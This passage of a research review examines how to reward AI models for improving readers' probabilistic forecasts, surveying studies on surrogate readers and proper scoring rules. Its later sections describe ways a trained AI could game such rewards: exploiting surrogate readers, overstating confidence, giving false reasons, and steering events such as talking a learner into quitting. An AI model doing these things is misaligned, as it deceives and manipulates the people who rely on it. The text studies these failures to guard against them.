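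The patterns were better at identifying poor forecasts than excellent ones. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by their combined score, average accuracy rose by 0.09 on the Brier scale from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.02 from the seventh to the ninth. A pattern of strong language called "Inevitable or Impossible" had a positive weight in the combined score, perhaps because some outcomes really are close to certain. A developer who penalised words like "impossible" might therefore make some good explanations worse.

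Human readers' ratings tracked the length of a rationale much more closely than the accuracy of its forecast. In the final season, other forecasters rated rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness, following a checklist from their forecasting training. Across 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each, the average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the forecast's accuracy, but 0.62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count). Length therefore accounts for about 38% of the variation in ratings (the square of its correlation), and accuracy for about 0.5%. Readers also underestimated the danger of extreme confidence. Extreme confidence was the strongest warning sign in a model that predicted accuracy from all the patterns and length together, but it had almost no weight in predicting the ratings.

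GPT-4o's combined score did better on these rationales, with a correlation of 0.23, but the comparison favored it. The researchers gave GPT-4o each forecast along with the reasoning, so it could check whether the reasoning supported the forecast, while the human raters saw only the reasoning. The researchers had also fitted the combined score to accuracy in earlier seasons. These advantages may explain much of the gap between 0.23 and 0.07, but they don't explain why people rated long texts so highly.

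The bigger limitation for scoring a persuader is that the study measures the writer's accuracy rather than the reader's. A long rationale with a poor forecast may still contain facts that help someone else. The raters had already made their own forecasts on the same questions and could revise them after rating a rationale, but the analysis leaves these revisions out. The outcomes are now known, so a researcher could apply the 2022 formula to the revisions and test whether the rationales that raters liked also made their forecasts more accurate.

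The wording of the rating question may matter too. In a separate experiment with 42,809 rationales, people rated how helpful each one was for updating their own forecasts. These ratings correlated at 0.19 with the writer's accuracy, slightly better than the 0.16 for the model's combined score. The questions, the participants and the form of the forecasts also differed from the earlier tournament, so the wording may not be the cause. Still, a developer who needs a quick rating before events resolve should probably ask how much an explanation helped people update their forecasts, rather than how good it was in general.

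Even then, the rating works better as a filter than as a training reward. In the older tournament, low ratings helped identify poor forecasts, but among the top third of rationales, a higher rating was unrelated to accuracy. Training an AI on such ratings would push its messages into that top range. It could then keep raising its reward by writing longer messages without improving anyone's forecast.

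## Training a language model on its readers' forecasts

A developer can train a language model directly on what readers believe after reading its explanations, instead of on how highly people rate them. Band and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. Their model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the log score of those probabilities.

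### Two stages of training

The questions came from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with known answers. One is about a classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel (*Treasure Island*). Another language model turned each question into a request for a paragraph, in this case about that book.

Language models often state everything with the same confidence, and training can't reinforce expressions of doubt that a model never produces. The first stage therefore teaches the model to say how sure it is. For each of 10,000 questions, Llama wrote eight paragraphs, and Anthropic's Claude 2 merged them into one summary, giving each claim a confidence based on how many of the paragraphs contained it. If six paragraphs named *Treasure Island* and two named *Kidnapped*, the summary might give them 75% and 25%. Band and colleagues then trained Llama to write such summaries directly.

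The second stage uses the readers' forecasts. The model writes paragraphs for 40,000 more questions, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kinds of paragraphs that earn higher rewards. Having people or Claude read every paragraph would be too slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a surrogate reader to imitate Claude's forecasts. It has two parts. One lists every answer the paragraph offers to the question, and the other goes through the list and predicts the probability a reader would assign to each answer. Answers that aren't on the list get a probability of 0.

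Because the surrogate judges each answer separately, its probabilities may not add up to 1. A paragraph could then earn more by making several incompatible answers all sound likely. A normalisation term prevents this:

Reward = ln(probability of the right answer) − λ × |1 − sum of all the probabilities|

Suppose the surrogate gives 0.6 to *Treasure Island* and 0.4 to *Kidnapped*. A bolder paragraph that raises these to 0.9 and 0.6 adds ln(1.5), or about 0.41, to the log score whichever answer is right. If λ were 0.5, the penalty would be only 0.25, so exaggerating would increase the reward. Band and colleagues prove that any λ above 1 makes the reward strictly proper. They used 5, which makes the penalty 2.5. To avoid infinite penalties, they also treated any probability below 0.0001 for the right answer as 0.0001. Like the capped log score that Ye and colleagues criticised, the resulting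 reward isn't quite proper, but this matters only for very unlikely answers.

A further penalty discourages the model from drifting far from where it started:

Penalty = 0.1 × ln(paragraph's probability under the trained model ÷ its probability under the first-stage model)

If training makes a paragraph 1,000 times as likely, the penalty is 0.69, the same as the gain in log score when a reader's probability for the right answer doubles. Training therefore favors a change only if it improves forecasts enough to outweigh the penalty, which makes the model less likely to produce strange text that happens to score well with the surrogate.

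### What readers gained

Band and colleagues compared their model with a version of Llama that they had trained for factuality by rewarding it when its paragraph gave the right answer. They told simulated and human readers to ignore what they already knew. In the table, accuracy is the share of questions on which the reader's top answer was right, and calibration error applies to the reader's confidence in that answer. The model had no extra training for the last four tests. For the biographies, both figures apply to individual claims instead of answers.

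| Test | Reader | Trained for factuality | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Simulated | 63.3%, error 0.367 | 61.0%, error 0.166 | 64.7%, error 0.108 |
| TriviaQA | Human | 59.6%, error 0.404 | 57.4%, error 0.163 | 60.1%, error 0.116 |
| *Jeopardy!* quiz questions | Simulated | 64.1%, error 0.359 | 62.5%, error 0.162 | 65.7%, error 0.088 |
| Science exams | Simulated | 56.1%, error 0.439 | 54.9%, error 0.313 | 56.9%, error 0.213 |
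| Biomedical questions | Simulated | 38.0%, error 0.620 | 38.5%, error 0.389 | 38.9%, error 0.342 |
| Biographies | Simulated | 39.9%, error 0.601 | 44.5%, error 0.301 | 46.8%, error 0.266 |

The fully trained model left readers about as accurate as the factuality-trained one did, and much better calibrated. But the factuality-trained model is a weak baseline for calibration. It hardly ever expresses doubt, so the simulated test assigned its answers a confidence of 100%, and human readers did almost the same. Its calibration error is therefore the share of wrong answers. On TriviaQA, readers who were always certain would have a Brier score of 0.367 for whether their top answer was right. Giving 63% every time would have improved their score to 0.232. A fixed label of "right 63% of the time" on every paragraph would thus have helped a lot, even though readers couldn't have used it to work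 out which paragraphs to doubt.

Band and colleagues knew about this problem and showed that readers of their model's paragraphs used a wide range of confidence levels, each fairly close to the observed frequency. That is good evidence that the model did more than hedge, though a proper score for the readers' forecasts would have been better. The researchers ruled out the log score for testing because readers sometimes gave the right answer a probability of 0, but the Brier score would have worked.

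Most of the improvement came before the model received any reward for readers' forecasts. With simulated readers on TriviaQA, the first stage accounts for 0.201 of the 0.259 reduction in calibration error, and the second for 0.058. With human readers, who judged 1,008 questions, the second stage reduced the error from 0.163 to 0.116, but the 95% intervals overlap slightly (0.135 to 0.192 and 0.091 to 0.145). The evidence that the forecast reward helps therefore comes mainly from simulated readers.

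Band and colleagues think that accuracy in the biographies rose partly because their models made more vague claims, which are easier to get right. Checking claims one by one rewards this hedging. The training reward discourages it, because a reader can't answer a specific question from a vague paragraph.

### From trivia to forecasts

Trivia questions have settled answers, so the model's uncertainty about them comes from gaps in its memory. Disagreement among eight paragraphs is a reasonable measure of such gaps. It works less well for forecasting whether the tram to the airport will open on time. If the chance is 0.8, all eight paragraphs may predict that it will, and the summary will then be far too confident. A developer would therefore have to replace the first stage with training in forecasting. The researchers' theory also assumes that the text can't change the answer, which is safe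 for trivia but not for every forecast.

Because readers are told to ignore what they know, this mostly tests how well the text conveys its level of confidence. Ana wouldn't ignore the headlines she has seen, and she might move only halfway towards the AI's figure. A model trained on her actual credences would have to account for that. With only a paragraph to read, she also couldn't ask what "fairly sure" means or mention what her cousin had heard about the signalling crew. Training on dialogue would need a surrogate reader that can also talk, which is harder to build.

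It also isn't clear how much a stronger model would gain from this training. Without it, GPT-4 answered 78% of TriviaQA questions correctly, but its calibration error was 0.220, twice that of the trained Llama. When the researchers showed GPT-4 eight examples of summaries with stated confidence, its error fell to 0.119. For a capable model, good examples may achieve much of what the training did for Llama.

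### Rewarding answers that listeners rightly accept or reject

A simpler approach is to record only whether a listener accepts an answer. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used the small language model Mistral-7B to write ten answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. Another copy of the model played the listener and estimated how likely it was to accept each answer. An estimate above 0.66, the median, counted as acceptance. The simulated listener tended to rely on its own knowledge even when told not to, so the researchers replaced the answer itself with a placeholder to make the listener judge by how the speaker expressed it.

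The researchers ranked the outcomes in this order:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (a tie).
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

They then used direct preference optimization, a method that makes the better-ranked of two answers more likely and the other less likely.

Five people judged answers from the original and trained models as if a teammate in a trivia game had given them. The researchers left out questions whose answers the participants knew, which left 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one. Participants accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, a 47% drop. The number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. The drop in accepted wrong answers is statistically significant, but a test with five people is weak evidence of how listeners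 in general would react.

Some of the improvement probably came from the model declining to answer. On a larger automated test, the share of questions without a usable answer rose from 0.8% to 25%. That can be good for listeners, since "I don't know" doesn't mislead them. The trained model also became more forceful when it was right. In one answer, it gave the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor with 100% confidence and the explanation "Duh," which may convince a listener but gives her no evidence.

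Acceptance has the same weakness as the right-side reward when used to reward forecasts, because moving a listener from 0.67 to 0.99 doesn't change the reward. The ranking also has a loophole, since a wrong answer that the listener rejects ranks as high as a right answer that she accepts. A model could therefore always get the top rank by giving absurd answers that nobody believes. This didn't happen in the experiment, where accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed about the same. A proper score applied to the listener's credence that the AI's answer is right would leave the loophole open. The tester closes it by fixing the claim before the AI speaks, as with the tram.

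### Scoring the model's own confidence

Most related work from 2025 and 2026 scores the confidence that a model states in its own answer, without any reader. The same loophole appears there, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* shows how to close it. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model says so, the expected reward is

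p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward rises with p, the probability that the answer is correct, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer. An unlimited log score would again let the model gain by answering wrongly on purpose. With p at 0.5, an honest answer would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0.

The method worked well on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers, and its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) applies a log score to the model's confidence in an answer it has already given, and *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the Brier score with confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

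In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) applied the Brier score to a model's own forecasts of real events. Their best system scored 0.190 on 1,265 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price. In some training runs, the model mixed Chinese with English or produced gibberish before giving its forecast. The reward depended only on the forecast, so the researchers had to add separate penalties for unreadable text. A reward based on a reader's credence would discourage gibberish directly, provided the gibberish confuses the surrogate as much as it confuses people.

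When a model says "80%", a reward based on Ana's forecast depends on whether she ends at 0.8, stays at 0.5, or misreads it and becomes certain. The own-confidence reward is the same in all three cases. Some methods that evaluate wording also don't measure her forecast. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites answers with better-chosen hedging phrases and uses a group of language models to estimate how much confidence the phrases convey. In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) have a language model turn a text into a list of points and score them against a reference text.

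Training on the model's own confidence is still a sensible first step, because it takes far fewer resources and gives the AI a good forecast to pass on. Training on readers' credences can then focus on communicating that forecast.

### Learning from real people's choices

The closest successor to the work of Band and colleagues is *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trained its surrogate on data from real people. Volunteers judged whether short social media posts were written by a person or an AI. A language model gave hints with each post, such as advice to look for informal phrases, but never stated a verdict. Over four months, 2,452 people made 21,263 choices and were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

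The researchers then trained a surrogate to predict what share of people would choose correctly after seeing a given post and its hints. On new posts, it predicted 71.0% of individual choices correctly. They estimated that no predictor given only the post and the hints could have exceeded 72.9%. They used the surrogate to train Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model, with a reward based on the logarithm of the predicted share.

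In a randomised test with 693 people, people chose correctly an estimated 63.7% of the time (95% interval 60.4% to 66.8%) when given the trained model's hints. Three other training methods did at least eight percentage points worse. One rewarded the model for its own correct verdicts, and another trained it to write hints that a language model preferred.

The third comparison is the most useful for anyone building a surrogate reader. It differed from the main method only in that Qwen, playing a human participant, made the 21,263 choices. With hints from a model trained this way, people chose correctly only 55.1% of the time. Qwen had chosen correctly 76.4% of the time as a participant, so it was a poor guide to what would help people who were close to guessing.

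The experiment measured choices instead of credences, but the log reward treats the share of people who choose an answer as if it were one listener's credence. If a post has a 0.8 chance of being by an AI, the expected reward is highest when 80% of people say "AI". On average, 68% of their choices are then right (0.8² + 0.2²), whereas 80% would be right if everyone said "AI". Shu and colleagues suggest comparing their reward with one that directly uses the predicted share of right choices. A developer who wants accurate credences would do better to ask each person for a probability and train the surrogate to predict those probabilities.

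### How a model exploits a surrogate reader

Training searches for text that gets a high reward from a surrogate reader, which never responds exactly as a person would. Where the surrogate responds differently to a phrase than people do, training can produce a message that gets a higher reward but leaves people less informed.

Suppose the tram has an 80% chance of opening on time, and the AI tries two messages. The first says "about 80%", and the second says that the builders are ahead of schedule on every part of the work.

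| Message | Surrogate's credence | People's credence | Expected Brier score with surrogate | Expected Brier score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About 80%" | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.1625 | 0.1600 |
| "Ahead on every front" | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.1600 | 0.1889 |

Training favours the second message because it improves the surrogate's score by 0.0025, even though it makes people's forecasts much worse. A surrogate that is right on average does little to prevent this, because training moves the AI towards the phrases on which the surrogate is wrong.

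Surrogates' predictions also tend to be too uniform. A proper score favours messages that everyone understands in the same way, but a surrogate that predicts only the average credence removes this incentive. The surrogate should predict a range of credences, and the developer should score each one and then average the scores.

Another danger is that a surrogate that learns alongside the AI may develop a private code with it. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) trained a model to write summaries that helped a listener model answer questions, and kept the listener fixed so that it couldn't adapt to new uses of words. However, a fixed surrogate keeps making the same mistakes, and the AI may find them if it is trained for long enough.

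Research on user simulators, models that play the user's part in a conversation, has found this kind of exploitation. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), AI agents trained with a simulator that repeatedly gave nearly the same replies learned to exploit its patterns, and did worse with a different simulator. More varied replies reduced the problem. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a simulator that readily agrees with an AI's mistakes can reward the AI for winning approval instead of completing the task.

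Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested the effect on 283 people. An assistant trained with a language model that played a user without having learned from real users' messages earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time. When the simulator had learned from those messages, people preferred the resulting assistant 58% of the time. Using a larger model to play the user didn't help. The study measured preferences, not forecasts, but as with Qwen's hints, the improvement came from using data from real people.

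### Checks with real people

The most direct check is to show people the trained model's messages and compare their credences with the surrogate's. The tester doesn't have to wait for questions to resolve, and luck in the outcomes doesn't affect the result. If individual credences vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 answers, each from a different person about a different message, estimate the average gap to within about 0.04, whereas detecting a small gain in accuracy might take 750 questions. Since errors in opposite directions can cancel, the tester should also check the gap separately for confident and cautious messages.

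The messages have to come from the current model. Band and colleagues trained their surrogate on paragraphs from the first-stage model, and a surrogate that works well on those may work poorly on what the model writes after 1,500 more training steps. A developer can save copies of the model at regular intervals and test each one on people. If the surrogate's score keeps improving while people's forecasts stop improving or get worse, the model has probably begun to exploit the surrogate. The developer can then go back to an earlier copy, or add people's answers to the surrogate's training data and continue.

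The results for Band and colleagues' model are reassuring by this standard. Calibration error was 0.116 with human readers and 0.108 with simulated ones, so the training carried over to people. One reason may be that the model often stated percentages, which are hard to misread.

But the human readers were not typical. Of 117 people who took a first test with a clear right answer, 32 passed, and the 15 best performers on a longer test went on to the main study. The researchers later dropped five whose judgments had stopped agreeing with Claude's. Since the surrogate had learned from Claude, this removed some of the people most likely to reveal its mistakes. Even after this filtering, readers' confidence in the final model's answers correlated at 0.89 with other readers' confidence but only 0.63 with Claude's. The first figure is imprecise because it comes from about 5% of the sample, but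 the gap suggests that people read these paragraphs in a similar way that Claude only partly matched. A stricter test would recruit ordinary readers and exclude only those who fail attention checks.

Between human tests, a developer can try the AI on user simulators it hasn't trained with. When Suh and colleagues did this, assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the simulator built from real users' messages, which matched the pattern they saw with people. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested its agents on nine unfamiliar user simulators. Such tests are cheap, but language models can misread text in the same ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks and found that the simulators were more uniform and cooperative, and often gave more favourable ratings. An AI that exploits a weakness all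 the simulators share would pass every simulated test, so the final test still needs people.

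## Checking how the accurate forecasts were produced

A persuader that passes these tests has made real people's forecasts more accurate, but its listeners might still object to how it did so. It may have overstated its confidence, given them a number without reasons, convinced them with something false, or changed the event they were forecasting. The score depends only on the final credence and the outcome, so a tester has to check for these separately.

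### Exaggerating to overcome a listener's doubts

As we saw with Ana, an AI can improve a wary listener's forecast by overstating its confidence. If a listener at 0.5 moves only halfway to any figure she hears, an AI that believes 0.7 gets an expected Brier score of 0.22 by saying 70% and 0.21, the best possible, by saying 90%. More generally, if she starts at b and covers a share s of the distance, an AI that believes r does best by stating

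b + (r − b)/s

or, if that falls outside the scale, 0% or 100%.

People usually move less than halfway towards advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. The table applies these shares to the example, along with the weight of about 0.6 that people gave a displayed AI forecast in a study described earlier.

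| Share of the distance covered | Expected Brier score if the AI says 70% | Best-scoring statement | Expected Brier score with that statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.228 | 100% | 0.212 |
| 37% | 0.226 | 100% | 0.210 |
| 48% | 0.221 | 92% | 0.210 |
| 60% | 0.216 | 83% | 0.210 |
| 100% | 0.210 | 70% | 0.210 |

The improvement is small, but so is the gain of 0.01 from a good conversation about interest rates, and training could reinforce either. Exaggeration also loses information. If listeners move 37% of the way to the AI's stated figure, the AI scores best by saying 100% for every event it considers more than 68.5% likely, so listeners can't tell which of those events are nearly certain. Exaggeration also harms the people who trust the AI most. If half the listeners accept its figure outright and half move halfway, the highest-scoring single statement is 74%. The doubters then reach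 62%, which is better than the 60% they would have reached if the AI had been honest, but the trusting listeners would have been exactly right with the honest figure.

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) deliberately produced this kind of exaggeration. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which period a painting came from, by moving a pointer along a scale to show their answer and confidence. They then saw advice and could move the pointer again. The researchers fitted a model of how people respond to advice and used it to find the displayed confidence that would give people's final answers the best log score. This is much like training with a surrogate reader, except that the training could change only the stated confidence, which ended up overstated.

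In tests with 50 new people per task, the inflated figures increased accuracy and confidence in the right answer on nearly all of the four tasks. In a British follow-up on two of the tasks, accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher than with the original figures. But the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64% to 73% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. The confidence measure is also linear, like Goldman's measure of true belief, so people can score higher by being too sure. Applying a proper score to the final pointer positions would be a better test. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead users and don't recommend using the method in practice.

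A later experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite effect. People identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points when the AI's average stated confidence was also 70%, but by only 7.2 points when it was 80%, because they accepted more wrong advice. The two experiments' results may differ because this AI was less accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues also saw smaller benefits on tasks where the advice was less accurate.

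Only 26% of the people given the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the overconfidence and gave them feedback after each question. This raised the share who noticed to 74%, but people then distrusted the AI's predictions as well as its confidence, and their final results didn't significantly improve.

With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for exaggeration. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to use an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right. Among those with an overconfident AI, the share of correct judgments rose from 55% in the first ten of fifty rounds to 87% in the last ten. But if Ana learns that "90%" from her AI means 0.7, and still moves only halfway, she ends at 0.6, the same forecast she would have made if the AI had honestly said 70%. The AI then has to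 exaggerate more to get the same score, and its numbers become less and less informative to anyone who doesn't know how much it exaggerates. Ana would also learn more slowly than the people in the experiment, which took about nine minutes, because forecasting questions take weeks or months to resolve.

Better information about the AI may not stop people from giving their own judgments too much weight. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) found that people still did this after the researchers told them how accurate they and their artificial advisers were, and that they did it most with the best advisers.

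A separate honesty constraint is the right remedy. The tester asks the AI for its own forecast in a separate session, scores it with a proper scoring rule, and requires any probability the AI states in the conversation to match it. Penalizing the difference instead also works if the penalty is large enough. If the penalty equals the squared gap between the two figures, the AI in the opening example still says 74%, and with ten times that penalty it says 70.5%. The reward based on listeners' forecasts must not affect the separate forecast, or the AI could learn to inflate both figures. Because wording such as "I'd be amazed if it were late" can exaggerate without a number, the tester should also ask other readers what probability it conveys.

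An AI can take account of what the listener believes and still be honest. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) adjusted an AI's stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies more closely among people with similar confidence in their own answers. In a card game, people then made the best guess only about two percentage points more often, but the adjustment made the AI's figures more informative without making them false.

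Hiding the questions from the AI in advance wouldn't prevent exaggeration, because an AI can overstate its confidence about everything it discusses. Excluding events that the AI can influence wouldn't prevent it either.

### Giving a number without reasons

An AI could also say "80%" without explaining why. As we saw earlier, a listener who gives that figure a weight of 0.6 already gets 84% of the possible gain, so a developer may find that explanations add little to the score.

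It can be reasonable for the listener to accept this. Most people rely on weather forecasts without asking for reasons. If the AI is more accurate than Ana and has read everything she has, averaging its forecast with hers counts the same headlines twice. Philosophers call replacing one's own reasons with an authority's view "pre-emption." *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses an alternative, in which people treat the AI's output as one reason alongside their own. Which approach gives the better forecast depends on whether the listener knows something the AI doesn't.

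When a listener has relevant information of her own, deferring to the AI can make her forecast worse. Ana's cousin had told her about the missing signalling crew, and accepting the AI's figure made her score 0.16 worse. But if only one listener in ten has such information, a loss of that size averages 0.016 across all listeners, while the others still gain 0.09 each. The AI's score therefore does little to discourage it from ignoring what its listeners know.

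Deference can also make a group less accurate while improving every member's forecast. Suppose 100 people each miss the well-founded probability by about 0.2, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, and the AI misses by 0.1. Leaving out the unavoidable part of the Brier score, each person has a penalty of 0.04 and the AI has 0.01. Everyone gains by copying the AI. But the average of the 100 original forecasts has a penalty of only

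0.04 × (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 0.0083

which is better than the AI's. Once everyone copies the AI, averaging their forecasts no longer removes any error. A reward based on individual listeners leaves out this loss, which matters to anyone who uses polls or prediction markets to learn what people know.

Listeners who defer may also stop noticing the AI's mistakes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. When a team started with the right answer, the AIs misled it only 1.7% of the time, but this rose to more than 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. If many AIs share the same training data and make the same errors, they will disagree less often, and people will have fewer signs that an answer is wrong.

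It's less clear that reasons solve this problem. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found that an AI's explanations helped people classify images while the AI was present, but led to no notable lasting improvement in their knowledge. People also tended to copy the AI's wrong answers. In Ming's forecasting pilot, people with greater reasoning ability made better forecasts without AI, but reasoning ability made almost no difference among people with AI. This could mean that people with AI reasoned less for themselves, though the pilot's data have the problems described earlier.

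A tester can measure the loss of private information directly. Before the conversation, the tester gives a random half of the listeners a true and relevant fact that the AI doesn't have. If the fact lowers the well-founded probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the two halves' final credences should differ by about 0.4. If they barely differ, the conversation has suppressed what the informed half knew. The AI can pass this test by asking listeners what they have heard before it gives its own forecast.

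Requiring the AI to be honest wouldn't stop listeners from simply adopting its number, because "80%" is an honest answer. Unannounced questions help more, since Ana can't use a number for the tram to make a forecast about the bridge, but a good explanation of why projects run late might help her. Penalising every bare number would be too strict, though, because sometimes a listener only wants a number.

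### Reaching the right number with false reasons

Suppose the AI knows from past projects that the tram has a 0.8 chance of opening on time, but falsely tells Ana that a new law fines builders for every day of delay. If this leads her to forecast 0.8, the AI gets the best possible expected score on the tram question.

The reward gives the AI no reason to prefer the truth when a falsehood works equally well. A falsehood can even score better, if Ana would move her forecast only halfway on hearing the dull fact that four in five such projects open on time. Listeners may not object, either. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which an AI's decision was right but its explanation was flawed, and most people didn't immediately doubt the decision but tried to make sense of the explanation.

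The harm appears on other questions. Suppose three other building projects in the city each have a 0.4 chance of finishing on time, and Ana starts at 0.5 on all of them. If she believes in the fines, she may raise her forecasts to 0.8 on these as well, which worsens her expected score by 0.15 on each. She gains 0.09 on the tram question, but over all four questions her expected score worsens by an average of 0.09.

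Experiments with images show similar harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes one in which people identified birds with an AI's help, and deliberately wrong explanations made them less accurate, especially non-experts. In another, on architectural styles, wrong explanations also made people worse at the task when they later worked without the AI. The size of the effect on forecasts is unknown, because the harm may have come partly from changes in people's trust in the AI, and because recognising a bird is quite different from forecasting a tram opening.

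Unannounced questions are a good defence, because the AI can't predict which other beliefs the tester will check. Some should be about the AI's reasons, such as whether the city fines builders for delays. The tester can score these without waiting for any event. But if all the questions come from the AI's claims, the AI can avoid risk by making no claims, so the tester should also draw questions from the wider subject.

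An honesty constraint is more direct. Fact-checkers, or a model with access to reliable sources, can check each claim the AI makes, and the developer can withhold the reward for a conversation that contains a serious falsehood. This wouldn't catch an AI that led listeners to an accurate forecast through a misleading selection of true facts, so unannounced questions are still necessary.

An experiment can show whether a false claim affected listeners' forecasts. The tester shows one group the original message and another group the same message without the false claim. If the first group's forecast is 0.8 and the second's is 0.6, the false claim caused the difference. This helps diagnose a persuader, but the false claim is objectionable even if the two forecasts match. Excluding events that the AI can influence would not stop it from giving false reasons.

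### Making the event easier to predict

The proof that a proper score rewards accuracy assumes that the event's probability p is fixed. But an AI that can change p can improve its score by making the event more predictable, because the unavoidable penalty, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to 0.0475 when p is 0.95.

Suppose Ana is halfway through an evening course in Portuguese and asks an AI whether she will finish it. Her true chance and her credence are both 0.5, so an AI that only informs her can't improve on an expected score of 0.25, where 0 is perfect. If the AI helps her plan her study time until she has a 0.95 chance and knows it, the expected score improves to 0.0475. But if it talks her into quitting tonight, she can forecast with near certainty that she won't finish, and the score is close to 0. The gain score doesn't fix this, because the AI still gets credit for the whole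 improvement.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a more alarming example, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers act on the forecast, and if it is 10%, 60% or 90%, their reaction makes the actual probability match it. The expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the 10% forecast, which calms customers, scores the same as the 90% forecast, which makes a bank run likely.

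*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) provides the best evidence that an AI's predictions can change people's behaviour. Participants could take both boxes or only the second. The first always held $1, and the second held $3 only if an AI had predicted that they would take it alone. Since the contents were already fixed, taking both always paid $1 more. Even so, 41% took only the second box when told an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided the contents.

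In another of Naito and Shirado's experiments, people played five rounds and saw the results each time. The AI always predicted the same choice for a given person, yet its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rise came from people the AI always predicted would take both boxes. Their second box was therefore always empty, so they had an obvious reason to start taking the first, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the rise. The experiment also tested an AI's predictions rather than people's forecasts of their own behaviour.

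When a forecast affects the outcome, a proper score can also reward a forecast that everyone knows to be inaccurate. Suppose each ten-point rise in Ana's forecast of finishing adds four points to her chance, because confidence makes her study more. If she forecasts q, her chance is

c = 0.36 + 0.4q

The only accurate forecast is 0.6, which gives her a 0.6 chance and an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the AI brings her to 0.8, her chance rises only to 0.68, but the expected score improves to 0.12² + 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.232. For a linear effect of strength a (here 0.4), setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives

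q − c = a(q − 0.5)

The gap between forecast and chance therefore grows with the AI's influence and with the forecast's distance from 0.5. If every ten points of added confidence raised Ana's chance by five points, and 0.6 were still the accurate forecast, the AI would score best by making her certain, even though her chance would then be only 0.8.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts can affect the event, every strictly proper score sometimes gives its best result to an inaccurate forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it lies at an extreme. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a score that makes the error as small as they like, provided there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the event. But such a score makes accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI may learn to forecast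 well only where accuracy matters most. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

Asking the AI for conditional forecasts instead, such as Ana's chance of passing an exam if she goes to classes and her chance if she studies alone, would still leave it a reason to lie, as Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Suppose the true chances are 0.5 with classes and 0.25 alone. If the AI reports both honestly, Ana chooses the classes and its expected Brier score is 0.25. If it falsely puts the chance with classes at 0.2, she studies alone and its expected score is 0.1875, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The false forecast is never scored, because nobody sees how Ana would have done with the classes.

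Hudson's solution is to compare two or more AIs with each other. Making the event more predictable then helps them all equally, so none gains an advantage. In small simulations, this kept models accurate about all the available choices, and the simulated user made better decisions than with ordinarily trained models.

A tester could adapt this by having a silent forecaster read the conversation and make its own forecast s. Subtracting its Brier score from Ana's gives an expected difference of

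(q − p)² − (s − p)²

The p(1 − p) term is gone, so the AI no longer benefits from predictability itself. It could still benefit by steering Ana towards choices whose results the silent forecaster misjudges, so this forecaster has to be accurate.

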